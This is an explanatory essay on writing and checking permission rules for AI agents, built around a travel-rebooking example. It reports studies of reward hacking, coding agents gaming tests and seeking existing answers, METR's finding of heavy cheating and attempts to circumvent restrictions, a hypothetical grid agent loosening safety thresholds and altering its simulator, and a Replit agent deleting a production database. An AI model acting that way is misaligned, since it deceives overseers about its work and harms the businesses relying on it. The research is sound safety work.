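Comparing independent translations takes none of the principal's time, but they can agree and still be wrong, because models tend to repeat the same mistakes. Dai and colleagues had a model write 30 specifications for a program that must find the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such position. Eight attempts contained the same error, which allowed −1 even when such a position existed, and only five were correct. Choosing the most common answer would have selected the faulty specification.

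One solution is to have the model write the specification in two languages built for the task. Both can express the right answer but divide it into different pieces, so the model can't convert one version into the other just by swapping words. The system accepts the result only if a solver, a program that settles questions of logic, proves the two versions equivalent.

Compared with the best alternative, which included voting, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming tasks and by 42.9% on another. The new method's accepted specifications that weren't too tight rejected 98.6% and 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative. The gains depended on the two languages having different structures.

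A company could imitate this by having a model write each rule in both Cedar and Rego, but it might gain little. Both languages can state who may do what under which conditions in much the same way, so the model could easily make the same mistake in both. A rule and a table of worked examples would be less alike, so the model might be less likely to repeat a mistake.

Using different languages also can't restore information that the source text lacks. If a model interprets "arrive" as "land" in both versions, a solver will find them equivalent and the traveller may still miss the meeting. Disagreement between versions is more useful. In one of Dai and colleagues' cases, it exposed an ambiguity in the task description, the kind of problem a principal can settle with one answer.

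### Stability under paraphrase

Rewording the request is a cheaper way to get a second translation. "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting" and "The vendor has changed our meeting, so please change my trip" should lead to the same rules. Stability under paraphrase measures how close they come. If A and B are the sets of actions that the two resulting rules permit, then:

stability = 1 − (number of actions in only one set) / (number of actions in at least one set)

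Suppose A contains 10 actions, B contains 9, and they share 8. Two actions are only in A and one is only in B, so the rules differ on three actions. Together, the rules permit 10 + 9 − 8 = 11 different actions. Stability is therefore 1 − 3/11, or about 0.73.

The three disputed actions are more useful than the score. If the two wordings mean the same thing, at least one rule is wrong about each disputed action. That makes at least three errors in total, with at least two in the same rule. Software can work this out without knowing what the traveller wants, but only if the paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original request. "Please change my flight" leaves out the hotel, so a rule based on it should be different.

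A perfectly stable rule can still be wrong. If both wordings produce rules that permit the same ten flights, stability is 1 even if the traveller would accept only six of them. This can happen whenever the two wordings omit the same detail or the model misreads both in the same way. Even a model that ignored the request and always wrote the same rule would have perfect stability.

The score also depends on which actions the tester includes. Adding twenty similar flights that both rules permit would raise stability from 0.73 to about 0.90 (28/31) without improving either rule.

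### Can people approve a rule by reading it?

Many companies would ask someone to read the rules and approve them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well this works with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant saw the starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a set of rules written in signal temporal logic, and had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win.

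Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have scored about 33%, but approving every specification would have scored about 50%, because half of them were valid.

Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed their team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that some people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although the question was about all possible plans. This habit is dangerous in someone reviewing an agent's permissions, because a rule that allows the right booking may also allow a terrible one.

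Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were very confident in their answers whether or not they were right.

The task was harder than reading a typical travel rule. Participants had to think through every possible plan in an unfamiliar game, while reading a Cedar rule that caps a fare at $200 takes no such reasoning. The result is therefore better evidence about complicated rules, especially those that govern sequences of actions, than about simple ones.

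People also misunderstand what individual formulas mean. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well students in a logic course and researchers who already knew the notation understood linear temporal logic. In the later rounds of the study, students made errors in 23% to 24% of their translations from formulas into English, and researchers in 15%. Both groups did worse at translating English descriptions into formulas, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers.

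One common mistake was to assume that a formula applies at all times, even though nothing in it requires this. The rule that airline inventory must be less than 15 minutes old begins with "ALWAYS". Without that word, it would cover only the first moment of the task, but many readers might miss the difference.

People also misread the word "until". In standard linear temporal logic, "hold no fare until you have read the policy" also requires the agent to read the policy at some point. Half of the students in one round missed this kind of requirement at least once. Others thought that "x until y" requires x to stop when y begins, so they would expect the agent to hold a fare as soon as it has read the policy. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later found that even experts made mistakes, including with a version of the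 logic for sequences that end, as an agent's task does.

Training might help, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, and the trained groups did not do significantly better than the untrained group. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) takes a more targeted approach, using a tutor built around known misconceptions, such as the different readings of "until".

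Better displays haven't clearly helped either. Siu and colleagues showed specifications as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with Ye and Yin's use of English restatements. Siu and colleagues asked what would happen if an agent followed the rules, while Ye and Yin asked whether the rules matched what the user wanted. English may help users notice that a rule requires a blind to stay closed for only a moment, but it may not help them much in predicting every plan that a set of rules allows.

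Councilman and colleagues also use a model to make approval easier. The model writes the program, and the user confirms a short formal query designed to resemble English. Their verifier then checks the program against that query. In tests on 21 kinds of task, it confirmed 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones. These figures don't measure how often users would notice a wrong query.

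### An order for the checks

Nobody has tested which order of these checks works best, but it makes sense to run the automatic ones first and save the principal's attention for questions that only the principal can answer.

A company could translate the record several times, using different wordings and, for important rules, different languages. It could then apply each translation to realistic actions, such as last year's bookings, and list every action on which the translations disagree. Doing this first avoids refining a rule whose source text is ambiguous.

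The company could then pick the most promising rule and look for missing conditions by changing acceptable requests one detail at a time. After that, it could translate the rule back into English and check for anything in the record that is missing from the rule, and anything in the rule that is missing from the record. If the record clearly requires the same cabin and the rule doesn't, a programmer can fix the rule without asking anyone.

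The remaining disagreements go to the principal as concrete cases. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, because asking whether a single one is valid invites approval. Similarly, a traveller could choose between two decisions about a flight. The company should include a few cases on which all the translations agreed, since otherwise a shared mistake will never come up. For example, every translation might permit the 1.50 p.m. landing at the distant airport, which the traveller would reject immediately.

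The principal can then read the English version of the final rule and approve or correct it. The company should save the principal's answers as tests and rerun them whenever the rule changes, as happened with the approved tests in the TiCoder study.

Reviewing 29 randomly chosen bookings is reasonable for the $200 limit because it applies to every trip. For a single rebooking, the traveller might only need to say whether the return flight should move too and how long before the meeting the plane has to land.

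## How gaps in a specification cause failures in use

Even careful checking leaves some errors in a rule. The harm they cause depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

Suppose a rule permits 200 flights and the traveller would refuse only one of them, a non-refundable fare to a distant airport. An agent that picked at random would book that flight 0.5% of the time, but one that looked for the cheapest permitted flight would book it every time if it was the cheapest. It quite likely would be, because people pay extra for refundable tickets and convenient airports, and a rule that mentions neither leaves the agent free to give them up for a lower fare. A review of 29 of the permitted flights, chosen at random, would probably miss the bad one, since it would be in the sample only about 15% of the time.

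### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this problem. A person cares about several features of the world and is better off whenever any of them rises. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can rise only if another falls. The person can't list everything that matters, so they give the machine a proxy, an objective that stands in for their true goal but covers only some of the features. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

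If this process settles, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If a feature were any higher, the machine could still lower it and spend the freed resources on something that counts towards its score.

The paper's main theorem shows that, under two conditions, a machine given any incomplete proxy that rises with the features it covers will eventually push the person's wellbeing below any level, however low. The first condition is that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The second is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Roughly, it is enough for the second condition that each extra unit of a feature is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses.

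In a small example of this, twelve units are available for three goods, and the true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The machine's score counts only the first two goods. The last two columns show the same calculation with natural logarithms instead of square roots.

| Amounts of the three goods | Score (roots) | True value (roots) | Score (logs) | True value (logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
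| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95, 5.95, 0.1 | 4.88 | 5.19 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 5.9995, 5.9995, 0.001 | 4.90 | 4.93 | 3.58 | −3.32 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 3.58 | No lower limit |

With square roots, the score rises from 4 to 4.90 while the true value falls from 6 to 4.90. Taking the first two units from the third good lowers the true value by only 0.11, while taking the last two lowers it by 0.99. A machine that stopped searching early would therefore do little damage with the same faulty objective. The damage is also limited, because the third good can't contribute less than zero.

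Logarithms suit a good that the person can't do without, such as food, because the logarithm falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. The machine's score can rise by at most 0.81 in total, but the machine keeps taking from the third good for ever smaller gains.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more realistic example, a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's wellbeing, but can easily measure only some of these. If the system starts from a simple ranking and optimises any two of the four, the total value first rises and then falls below where it began. Early results would therefore look like evidence that the objective was good.

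The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that everything the person cares about competes for the same resources. If refundable tickets cost no more than others, an agent looking for cheap fares has no reason to avoid them. The machine in the model also never stops optimising, whereas a travel agent stops after one booking. The unlimited loss is therefore a poor prediction for a single trip. The tendency to sacrifice whatever the objective omits is more general, and the non-refundable fare to a distant airport is one example.

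### Holding the rest still, or revising the objective

Two remedies work in the same model. In the first, the machine must leave every omitted feature unchanged, so any gain in its score is a gain in true value. If the machine starts from 2, 6 and 4 units in the square-root example and can't touch the third good, it will even out the first two at 4 units each, which raises the true value from 5.86 to 6. "Move the outbound flight and leave the rest of the trip alone" is such a rule. This kind of rule is harder to follow than it sounds, because the machine has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed.

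The second remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the machine could do enormous damage before the first revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted feature only to raise a listed one. A proxy covering the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they use will then make the person better off, as long as the world stays close to the state for which the person chose the proxy.

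Combining the remedies leads to the best possible result. At each revision, the proxy covers two goods, the one where an extra unit adds the most value and the one where it adds the least, and the machine leaves the other unchanged. Starting from 9, 2 and 1 units, the machine would first even out the first and third goods, giving 5, 2 and 5. The next two revisions could give 3.5, 3.5 and 5, then 4.25, 3.5 and 4.25. The true value rises from 5.41 to 5.89, 5.98 and 5.99, approaching the maximum of 6. This works only if the person revises the objective faster than the machine can do serious damage and the machine does not interfere with the revisions.

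### When can a proxy be gamed at all?

Some incomplete objectives are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "hackable" if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, that it ranks in the opposite order from the true reward:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is the average total reward that a way of behaving earns. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. If the robot gets credit only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the opposite. If it gets credit for the attic and the bedroom, it will never prefer a set of rooms that the owner values less, even though the objective still ignores the kitchen.

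That changes if the robot may act at random. A plan that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A plan that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom with 90% probability, scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner. The first plan therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the second is better for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the machine can choose any way of behaving, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if it rates them all the same and is therefore useless. If the machine must choose from a finite list of behaviours, there is always an unhackable proxy between these extremes. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either what the machine can do or how hard it optimises.

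They acknowledge that this definition is very strict. A tiny reversal between two plans that no machine would ever find makes a proxy hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs when optimising a reasonable proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. Whether an outcome counts as hacking depends heavily on the base policy. Moving to 5, 5 and 2 units is a loss compared with equal shares, but a clear improvement on 10, 1 and 1, which is worth 5.16.

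Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell an extremely capable agent to make a fixed, outcome-based objective safe. The designer could describe one safe outcome in full, but the agent may be unable to bring it about, so the designer needs to describe others too. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the list needs about a million entries. The lower bound they prove multiplies the length of this list by a quantity that grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

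Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent with the same objective would achieve very little, good or bad. They also prove that an imperfect objective can be useful if its designers limit the agent's capability by the right amount.

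The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The paper relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes, but learning the value of one group still reveals nothing about the others. People's preferences are more regular. For example, a traveller who would hate to miss Tuesday's meeting would probably hate to miss Thursday's. The proof therefore supports the claim that more capable agents need better objectives more strongly than the claim that a very capable agent will almost inevitably cause a catastrophe.

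### Do these results apply to permission rules?

A permission rule sets a limit but doesn't reward the agent for approaching it. For example, a policy engine that denies fare increases above $200 gives the agent no reason to spend $199. Marklund and colleagues draw a similar distinction between objectives based on outcomes, which their results cover, and objectives based directly on actions. Permission rules apply to actions, so none of these theorems covers permission rules alone.

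A principal gives an agent a goal as well as rules, and the agent looks for the best way to achieve that goal within the rules. If the goal omits something the principal cares about, only the rules can protect it.

In the square-root example, suppose a rule requires at least 3 units for the third good. A machine that counts only the first two goods will then allocate 4.5, 4.5 and 3, which has a true value of 5.97, close to the maximum of 6. A rule that caps each good at 7 units is perfectly enforceable but has no effect, because the machine's original allocation of 6, 6 and 0 is already within the cap and the rule doesn't stop it from giving the third good nothing.

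A company that tells its agent to "rebook as cheaply as possible" should therefore look for anything that matters to the traveller but appears in neither the goal nor the rules. In the travel record, these gaps include refundability and the journey from the airport.

The wording of the goal matters too. An agent told only to "rebook the trip" has nothing to optimize, so it might take the first flight that satisfies the rules. Its chance of choosing a bad flight would then be closer to the share of bad flights among the permitted ones. Adding "as cheaply as possible" could make that chance much higher, even if the rules stayed the same.

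An agent can cause harm without an extreme objective if its limits are loose enough. In July 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a business relies on. They cite a report that traced the deletion to a configuration giving the agent write access to live systems during development work. A narrower permission would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

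### Permitted steps that add up to something forbidden

Rules that judge each action separately can also leave gaps between actions. Armesto and Kolb express this as a condition on a whole sequence of actions, α = (a₁, …, aₖ):

α is allowed only if every aⱼ is in its delegation envelope and G(α) holds

G stands for the rules about the sequence as a whole, including the order of steps, the total risk and whether an approval for one step carries over to the next. In the payment example, one person may draft or approve a payment but not both, so a person who does both violates G even though each step is allowed on its own. Conversely, by approving a complete workflow, a supervisor may authorise steps that would be forbidden outside it.

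Suppose the best flight for the traveller costs $380 more than the original, and the rule caps each change at $200. The agent could switch to a flight that costs $190 more, then to the best one for another $190. Both changes comply, and the log shows two routine rebookings. An agent that doesn't search for combinations of changes would be unlikely to find this sequence, but a capable planner that treats the cap as one more constraint could find it without intending to evade the rule.

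Comparing each new fare with the original booking instead of the latest one would close this gap, but other gaps need their own fixes. For example, a rule that permits holding a fare might unintentionally let the agent hold fares on twelve flights at once.

Reviewing every combination of operations is impractical. An agent with 40 permitted operations has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, before counting different orders or repeats. Limiting totals that matter, such as money spent, messages sent or records read, is more practical because one limit covers every sequence that would exceed it, though the principal still has to know which totals matter.

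### Agents that satisfied the test and missed the point

Most of the recent evidence of agents that meet the letter of a task but miss its intent comes from software development, because automated tests act as a specification that researchers can compare with what the developer wanted.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks. They ranged in size from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each agent received a written description and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the description required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test would use both in one query.

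The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the coding agent Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The gap was generally larger for bigger programs. For each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More attempts didn't reliably close the gap and often widened it in the worst cases.

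Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that sincerely tries to build a database but can't get its parts to work together would show the same gap as one gaming the tests. Some cases are clearly reward hacking. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the test inputs, which satisfied the visible specification but was useless for anything else.

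Stronger models had smaller gaps. The measure includes honest failure, so better programming skill should reduce it even if capability makes a faulty objective more dangerous. The finding is weak evidence about how hard a strong model will search for a loophole when it can't solve a problem.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether coding models search for existing solutions to the tasks they are given. Gui ran nine models three times on each of 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, with the known solutions removed and internet access blocked so that there was nothing to find. Nearly every model still tried to obtain an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest tasks and often after an honest attempt had stalled.

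The tasks were chosen to be hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary work. Gui also had to decide what counted as cheating, and accepted looking through a project's history with a routine command or remembering the solution from training. A developer who only wants a bug fixed might be happy for the agent to find an existing fix. In that case, the developer and the test designer want different things from the same written task.

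How an evaluation treats cheating can completely change its result. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) published a note on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when the model can complete it half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup.

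| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting cheating as success multiplies the estimate by about 24, because any attempt that passes the task's checks then counts. Excluding the cheating attempts is also a problem, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that the prompts and the exact task wording may affect how often a model cheats, which suggests that better instructions could reduce the problem.

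Agents also sometimes go beyond what they are authorised to do. METR says that incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts to circumvent restrictions.

All three evaluations used tests with a definite pass mark, which gives an agent a clear target and an incentive to aim at it. An AI agent booking travel has no hidden test to discover, but it could still treat "find a flight that passes the policy check" as the task, especially if the check is its only feedback. None of these studies measures how often that happens outside programming.

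### What tight rules cost

A company could respond to these failures by forbidding more, but the first effect of a rule that is too tight is to block useful work. Agents completed fewer tasks under the full *Bounded Agents* system, while Hong and colleagues' code checks caused no measurable loss. One plausible reason is that their checks enforced rules that a correct solution already had to follow, whereas *Bounded Agents* derived narrower limits for each task. The high block rates that Mondl and colleagues reported don't show how much useful work was lost, because nobody judged which of the blocked actions were acceptable.

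If the system asks for approval instead of blocking the action, the burden falls on the person who has to answer. Wang and colleagues warn that a single request to restructure some login code can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command or outside service, and that users will start to approve them without reading. As evidence, they cite earlier research in which people clicked through more than 90% of one type of browser security warning. But that is a different kind of decision, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure approval fatigue in agent users themselves. Yan's experiment doesn't provide that evidence either, since it isn't clear that too many prompts caused its participants' approvals.

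The mechanism is still plausible. An example with invented numbers shows how a tighter rule could make things worse. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions a day, two of them harmful. Under the tighter rule, the user has to review all 50, stops paying attention, and notices only 40% of the harmful ones, so an average of 1.2 get through. Under a looser rule, the user reviews only ten, stays attentive, and notices 90% of the harmful ones among them. Even if only one of the two harmful actions is reviewed and the other goes ahead automatically, an average of 1.1 get through, and the user has 40 fewer prompts to answer. If the user's attention held up better under the tighter rule, that rule would be safer.

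Users can also switch a protection off. Many products offer an "always allow" option, which can turn a rule that was slightly too tight into one that is far too loose. A traveller tired of approving fares $5 over the limit might permanently allow bookings, and the agent could then spend $2,000 without asking. Wang and colleagues point out that such permissions accumulate because products have no principled way to narrow them again. This is an observation about product design, and they give no figures for how often tight rules lead people to widen permissions.

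A company can check its own system for some of these problems. If employees approve 98 of every 100 requests that a rule sends them, the rule may be too strict, or the employees may not be reading the requests. Adding a few harmless simulated requests that employees should refuse would help the company tell which.

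## Deciding what the agent does when the rules are silent

A company can tighten or loosen its rules only for situations someone has thought of. It also has to decide what the agent should do in situations no one anticipated.

### Why every specification leaves cases open

Economists call a contract "complete" if it states what each party must do and what each receives in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that people can rarely write such a contract for a human agent, and that the same obstacles prevent designers from fully specifying what they want from an AI system. A contract may leave out a situation because its author didn't think of it, because covering it seemed more trouble than it was worth, or because it depends on facts that nobody could verify afterwards. For example, a contract to deliver 100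 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably didn't intend to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop.

Leaving a gap can also be sensible if the parties expect to learn more later and plan to renegotiate or let a court fill it. A traveller who doesn't know how long the meeting will last has a similar reason to leave the return flight open. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign a value to each.

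In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly argued that rules have an "open texture", because general terms have clear cases and borderline ones. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that this happens because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and because their aims are partly unsettled until an unforeseen one arises. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they had never weighed quiet against a child's enjoyment of a toy.

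Together, these arguments rest on three premises:

1. The author of a specification can't consider every situation in which the agent will act.
2. General terms don't settle how they apply to every situation.
3. In some situations nobody considered, the principal has no settled wish that the author could have recorded.

Either of the first two premises is enough to leave some cases without a rule, and because of the third, more careful drafting can't cover them all. The first premise is false for a very narrow task, such as choosing one of three delivery options, but hard to deny for an agent that can visit any website.

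### Does a default of denial settle every case?

A policy engine such as Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, so it returns a decision even when the rules are silent. But this default doesn't establish what the principal wants, and refusing can do harm. For example, an agent that turns down the last suitable flight makes the traveller miss the meeting.

The default of denial also applies only when no rule permits the action. Suppose the agent finds a domestic flight in the same cabin that costs $80 less than the next-best option and lands at 12.40 a.m. on the day of the 3 p.m. meeting. Armesto and Kolb's sample rules let the agent hold this fare, because the flight arrives before the meeting and meets the other conditions. Neither the rules nor the record covers what the traveller would care about most, such as whether trains run at that hour or who pays for the extra hotel night.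 The engine still doesn't apply the default, because the rules permit the hold.

The words in the rule also have borderline cases. If the new plane has only one cabin, someone has to decide whether it counts as the "same cabin" before the engine can permit or deny anything.

A company could make some of these gaps visible by recording the range of cases it had in mind. For example, if everyone had assumed that flights would land between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., the system could ask the traveller about any flight that lands outside those hours. This works only for features that someone thought to record.

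Products differ in their defaults. Wang and colleagues contrast the coding tool Aider, which doesn't isolate the agent from the user's machine, with OpenAI's Codex, which runs it in a container without network access. They describe the open default as convenient but prone to incidents, and the closed one as safe but obstructive.

### Four responses to a flight after midnight

Once something has flagged the 12.40 a.m. flight as unforeseen, the agent can respond in four ways.

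| Response | What the agent does | When it works well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Looks for another flight | Good alternatives exist | The traveller loses a flight they wanted |
| Ask | Describes the late arrival and lets the traveller choose | The traveller is available | The fare expires, or the question wakes the traveller |
| Infer from the purpose | Holds the fare, because the flight arrives in time for the meeting | The stated purpose covers what matters | The purpose doesn't mention sleep or hotel costs |
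| Follow outside norms | Does what a good travel agent would do | The people involved share a clear custom | The agent applies the wrong group's custom |

What the agent infers depends on how broadly it reads the purpose. The flight is fine if the purpose is only to reach the meeting, but it may not be if the traveller also needs to be alert there. The earlier safeguard, that a purpose may narrow permission but never widen it, limits what a broad reading can justify. The agent may reject a permitted flight because it would exhaust the traveller, but it may not exceed the $200 cap, even if the meeting is important.

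Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield favour using outside norms to fill gaps in the rules. In their example, a robot that earns reward only for moving boxes knocks over a vase in its path. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes walks around the vase, because law and custom add an implied term to the contract. If she ignored that term, she might owe damages, lose future work or feel ashamed. They conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need similar support from outside norms.

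They want agents that can work out what the surrounding community would require, rather than agents programmed with a fixed list of norms, because the right answer varies. The boxes might hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred. A language model learns something about such customs in training, but it still has to identify the relevant community. A company might expect its staff to avoid arrivals after midnight, while a student society might expect its members to take the cheapest flight.

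Someone also needs authority to decide when neither the rules nor custom gives an answer. Some economic models of incomplete contracts give this authority to the party whose decisions not covered by the contract most affect the value the parties create together. By analogy, the traveller might decide whether to arrive at night and the employer whether to pay for the extra hotel room. The analogy is harder to apply to the AI agent itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret giving an AI this authority as giving it the principal's true objective, which no one knows how to write down in full.

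### When is it worth asking?

Suppose asking costs q, a wrong action costs L, and the agent's proposed action is right with probability p. Acting without asking then costs (1 − p)L on average, while asking always costs q. Acting is better when:

(1 − p)L < q, so p > 1 − q/L

If a question costs the traveller $5 worth of time and attention, the thresholds are:

| Cost of a wrong action | Act without asking if p is above |
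|---|---|
| $50 | 0.9 |
| $500 | 0.99 |
| $5,000 | 0.999 |

If a mistake costs less than $5, the agent should never ask.

The agent can also refuse. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the traveller would accept the 12.40 a.m. flight, and that a wrong booking would cost $250 for a hotel room and another change. Booking the flight costs 0.4 × $250 = $100 on average. Refusing it costs 0.6 × $80 = $48 on average, because the traveller loses the $80 saving if they would have accepted. Asking costs $5, so the agent should ask. If the traveller is asleep and would pay $60 not to be woken, refusing is better.

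This assumes that the principal always answers correctly. If the principal is right with probability r, the threshold falls to r − q/L, because asking prevents fewer mistakes. With r = 0.95 and L = $5,000, an agent that is 95% sure would lose $250 on average by acting and $255 by asking. Both losses are high, so the agent should probably refuse or find a more careful reviewer.

The threshold fits into Armesto and Kolb's risk-sensitive envelope, which permits an action a if:

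Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

Here R(a) is the severity of the action and α is the required confidence, which must not fall as severity rises. They don't specify α, but 1 − q/L is a natural choice if L measures severity. But their probability is the chance that the action satisfies all four contracts, while p is the chance that the principal would accept it. The 12.40 a.m. flight almost certainly satisfies the sample record, but the traveller might still hate it.

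An agent's confidence that a person would approve an action also doesn't give it the authority to act. If a foreign trip needs a manager's approval, an agent that is 99.99% sure the manager would approve still has to ask.

### When the probabilities or prices are wrong

An agent is poorly calibrated when its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right, and this does the most damage when the stakes are high. Suppose an agent acts whenever it is at least 99.9% sure, but is right in only 99% of those cases. If a mistake costs $5,000, mistakes cost an average of $50 per action, ten times the $5 price of asking a question. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero note in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

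High thresholds are also hard to verify. The employer's review of 29 bookings could only rule out an error rate of 10% or more. To be equally confident that an agent is right more than 99.9% of the time, a company would need to see 2,995 correct actions in a row.

Some harms have no agreed dollar value. If an agent reveals a traveller's medical appointment to the employer, it is unclear whether L should be $500 or $5,000, but the choice changes the acceptable error rate tenfold. If the harm were treated as infinitely bad, the agent would have to ask before every action that had any chance of causing it. Interruptions and mistakes may also affect different people. If the traveller sets the threshold to avoid interruptions, the agent may ask less often than the employer, who pays for the mistakes, would want.

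A simpler approach is to require approval for certain types of action, whatever the agent's confidence. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as trading shares or sending an external email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. They also want agents to question requests that break no rule but are ambiguous in context. A rule based on the type of action avoids relying on unreliable probabilities, but it will be too strict for some harmless actions, such as sending an email to confirm a restaurant table.

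### Do agents ask at the right moments?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 programming and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Each task had three to five gaps that the agent couldn't fill by guessing or searching. For example, one task required counting "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps. The table shows how often each model solved a task at least once in three attempts.

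| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models could do most of the work but didn't find out what they needed to know. The scoring exaggerates the collapse because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four gaps in a task in about 14% of single attempts. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

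Asking every question at the start wouldn't have solved the problem, because many gaps became apparent only once the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the gaps when it could read the database task but couldn't explore the database.

Waiting also has a downside. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it at fixed points while the agent worked, whether or not the agent asked. The table shows the chance of at least one success in three attempts. The first two rows come from a general tool-use benchmark and the third from a code-repair benchmark.

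| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way through | Supplied 90% of the way through | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, such as which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

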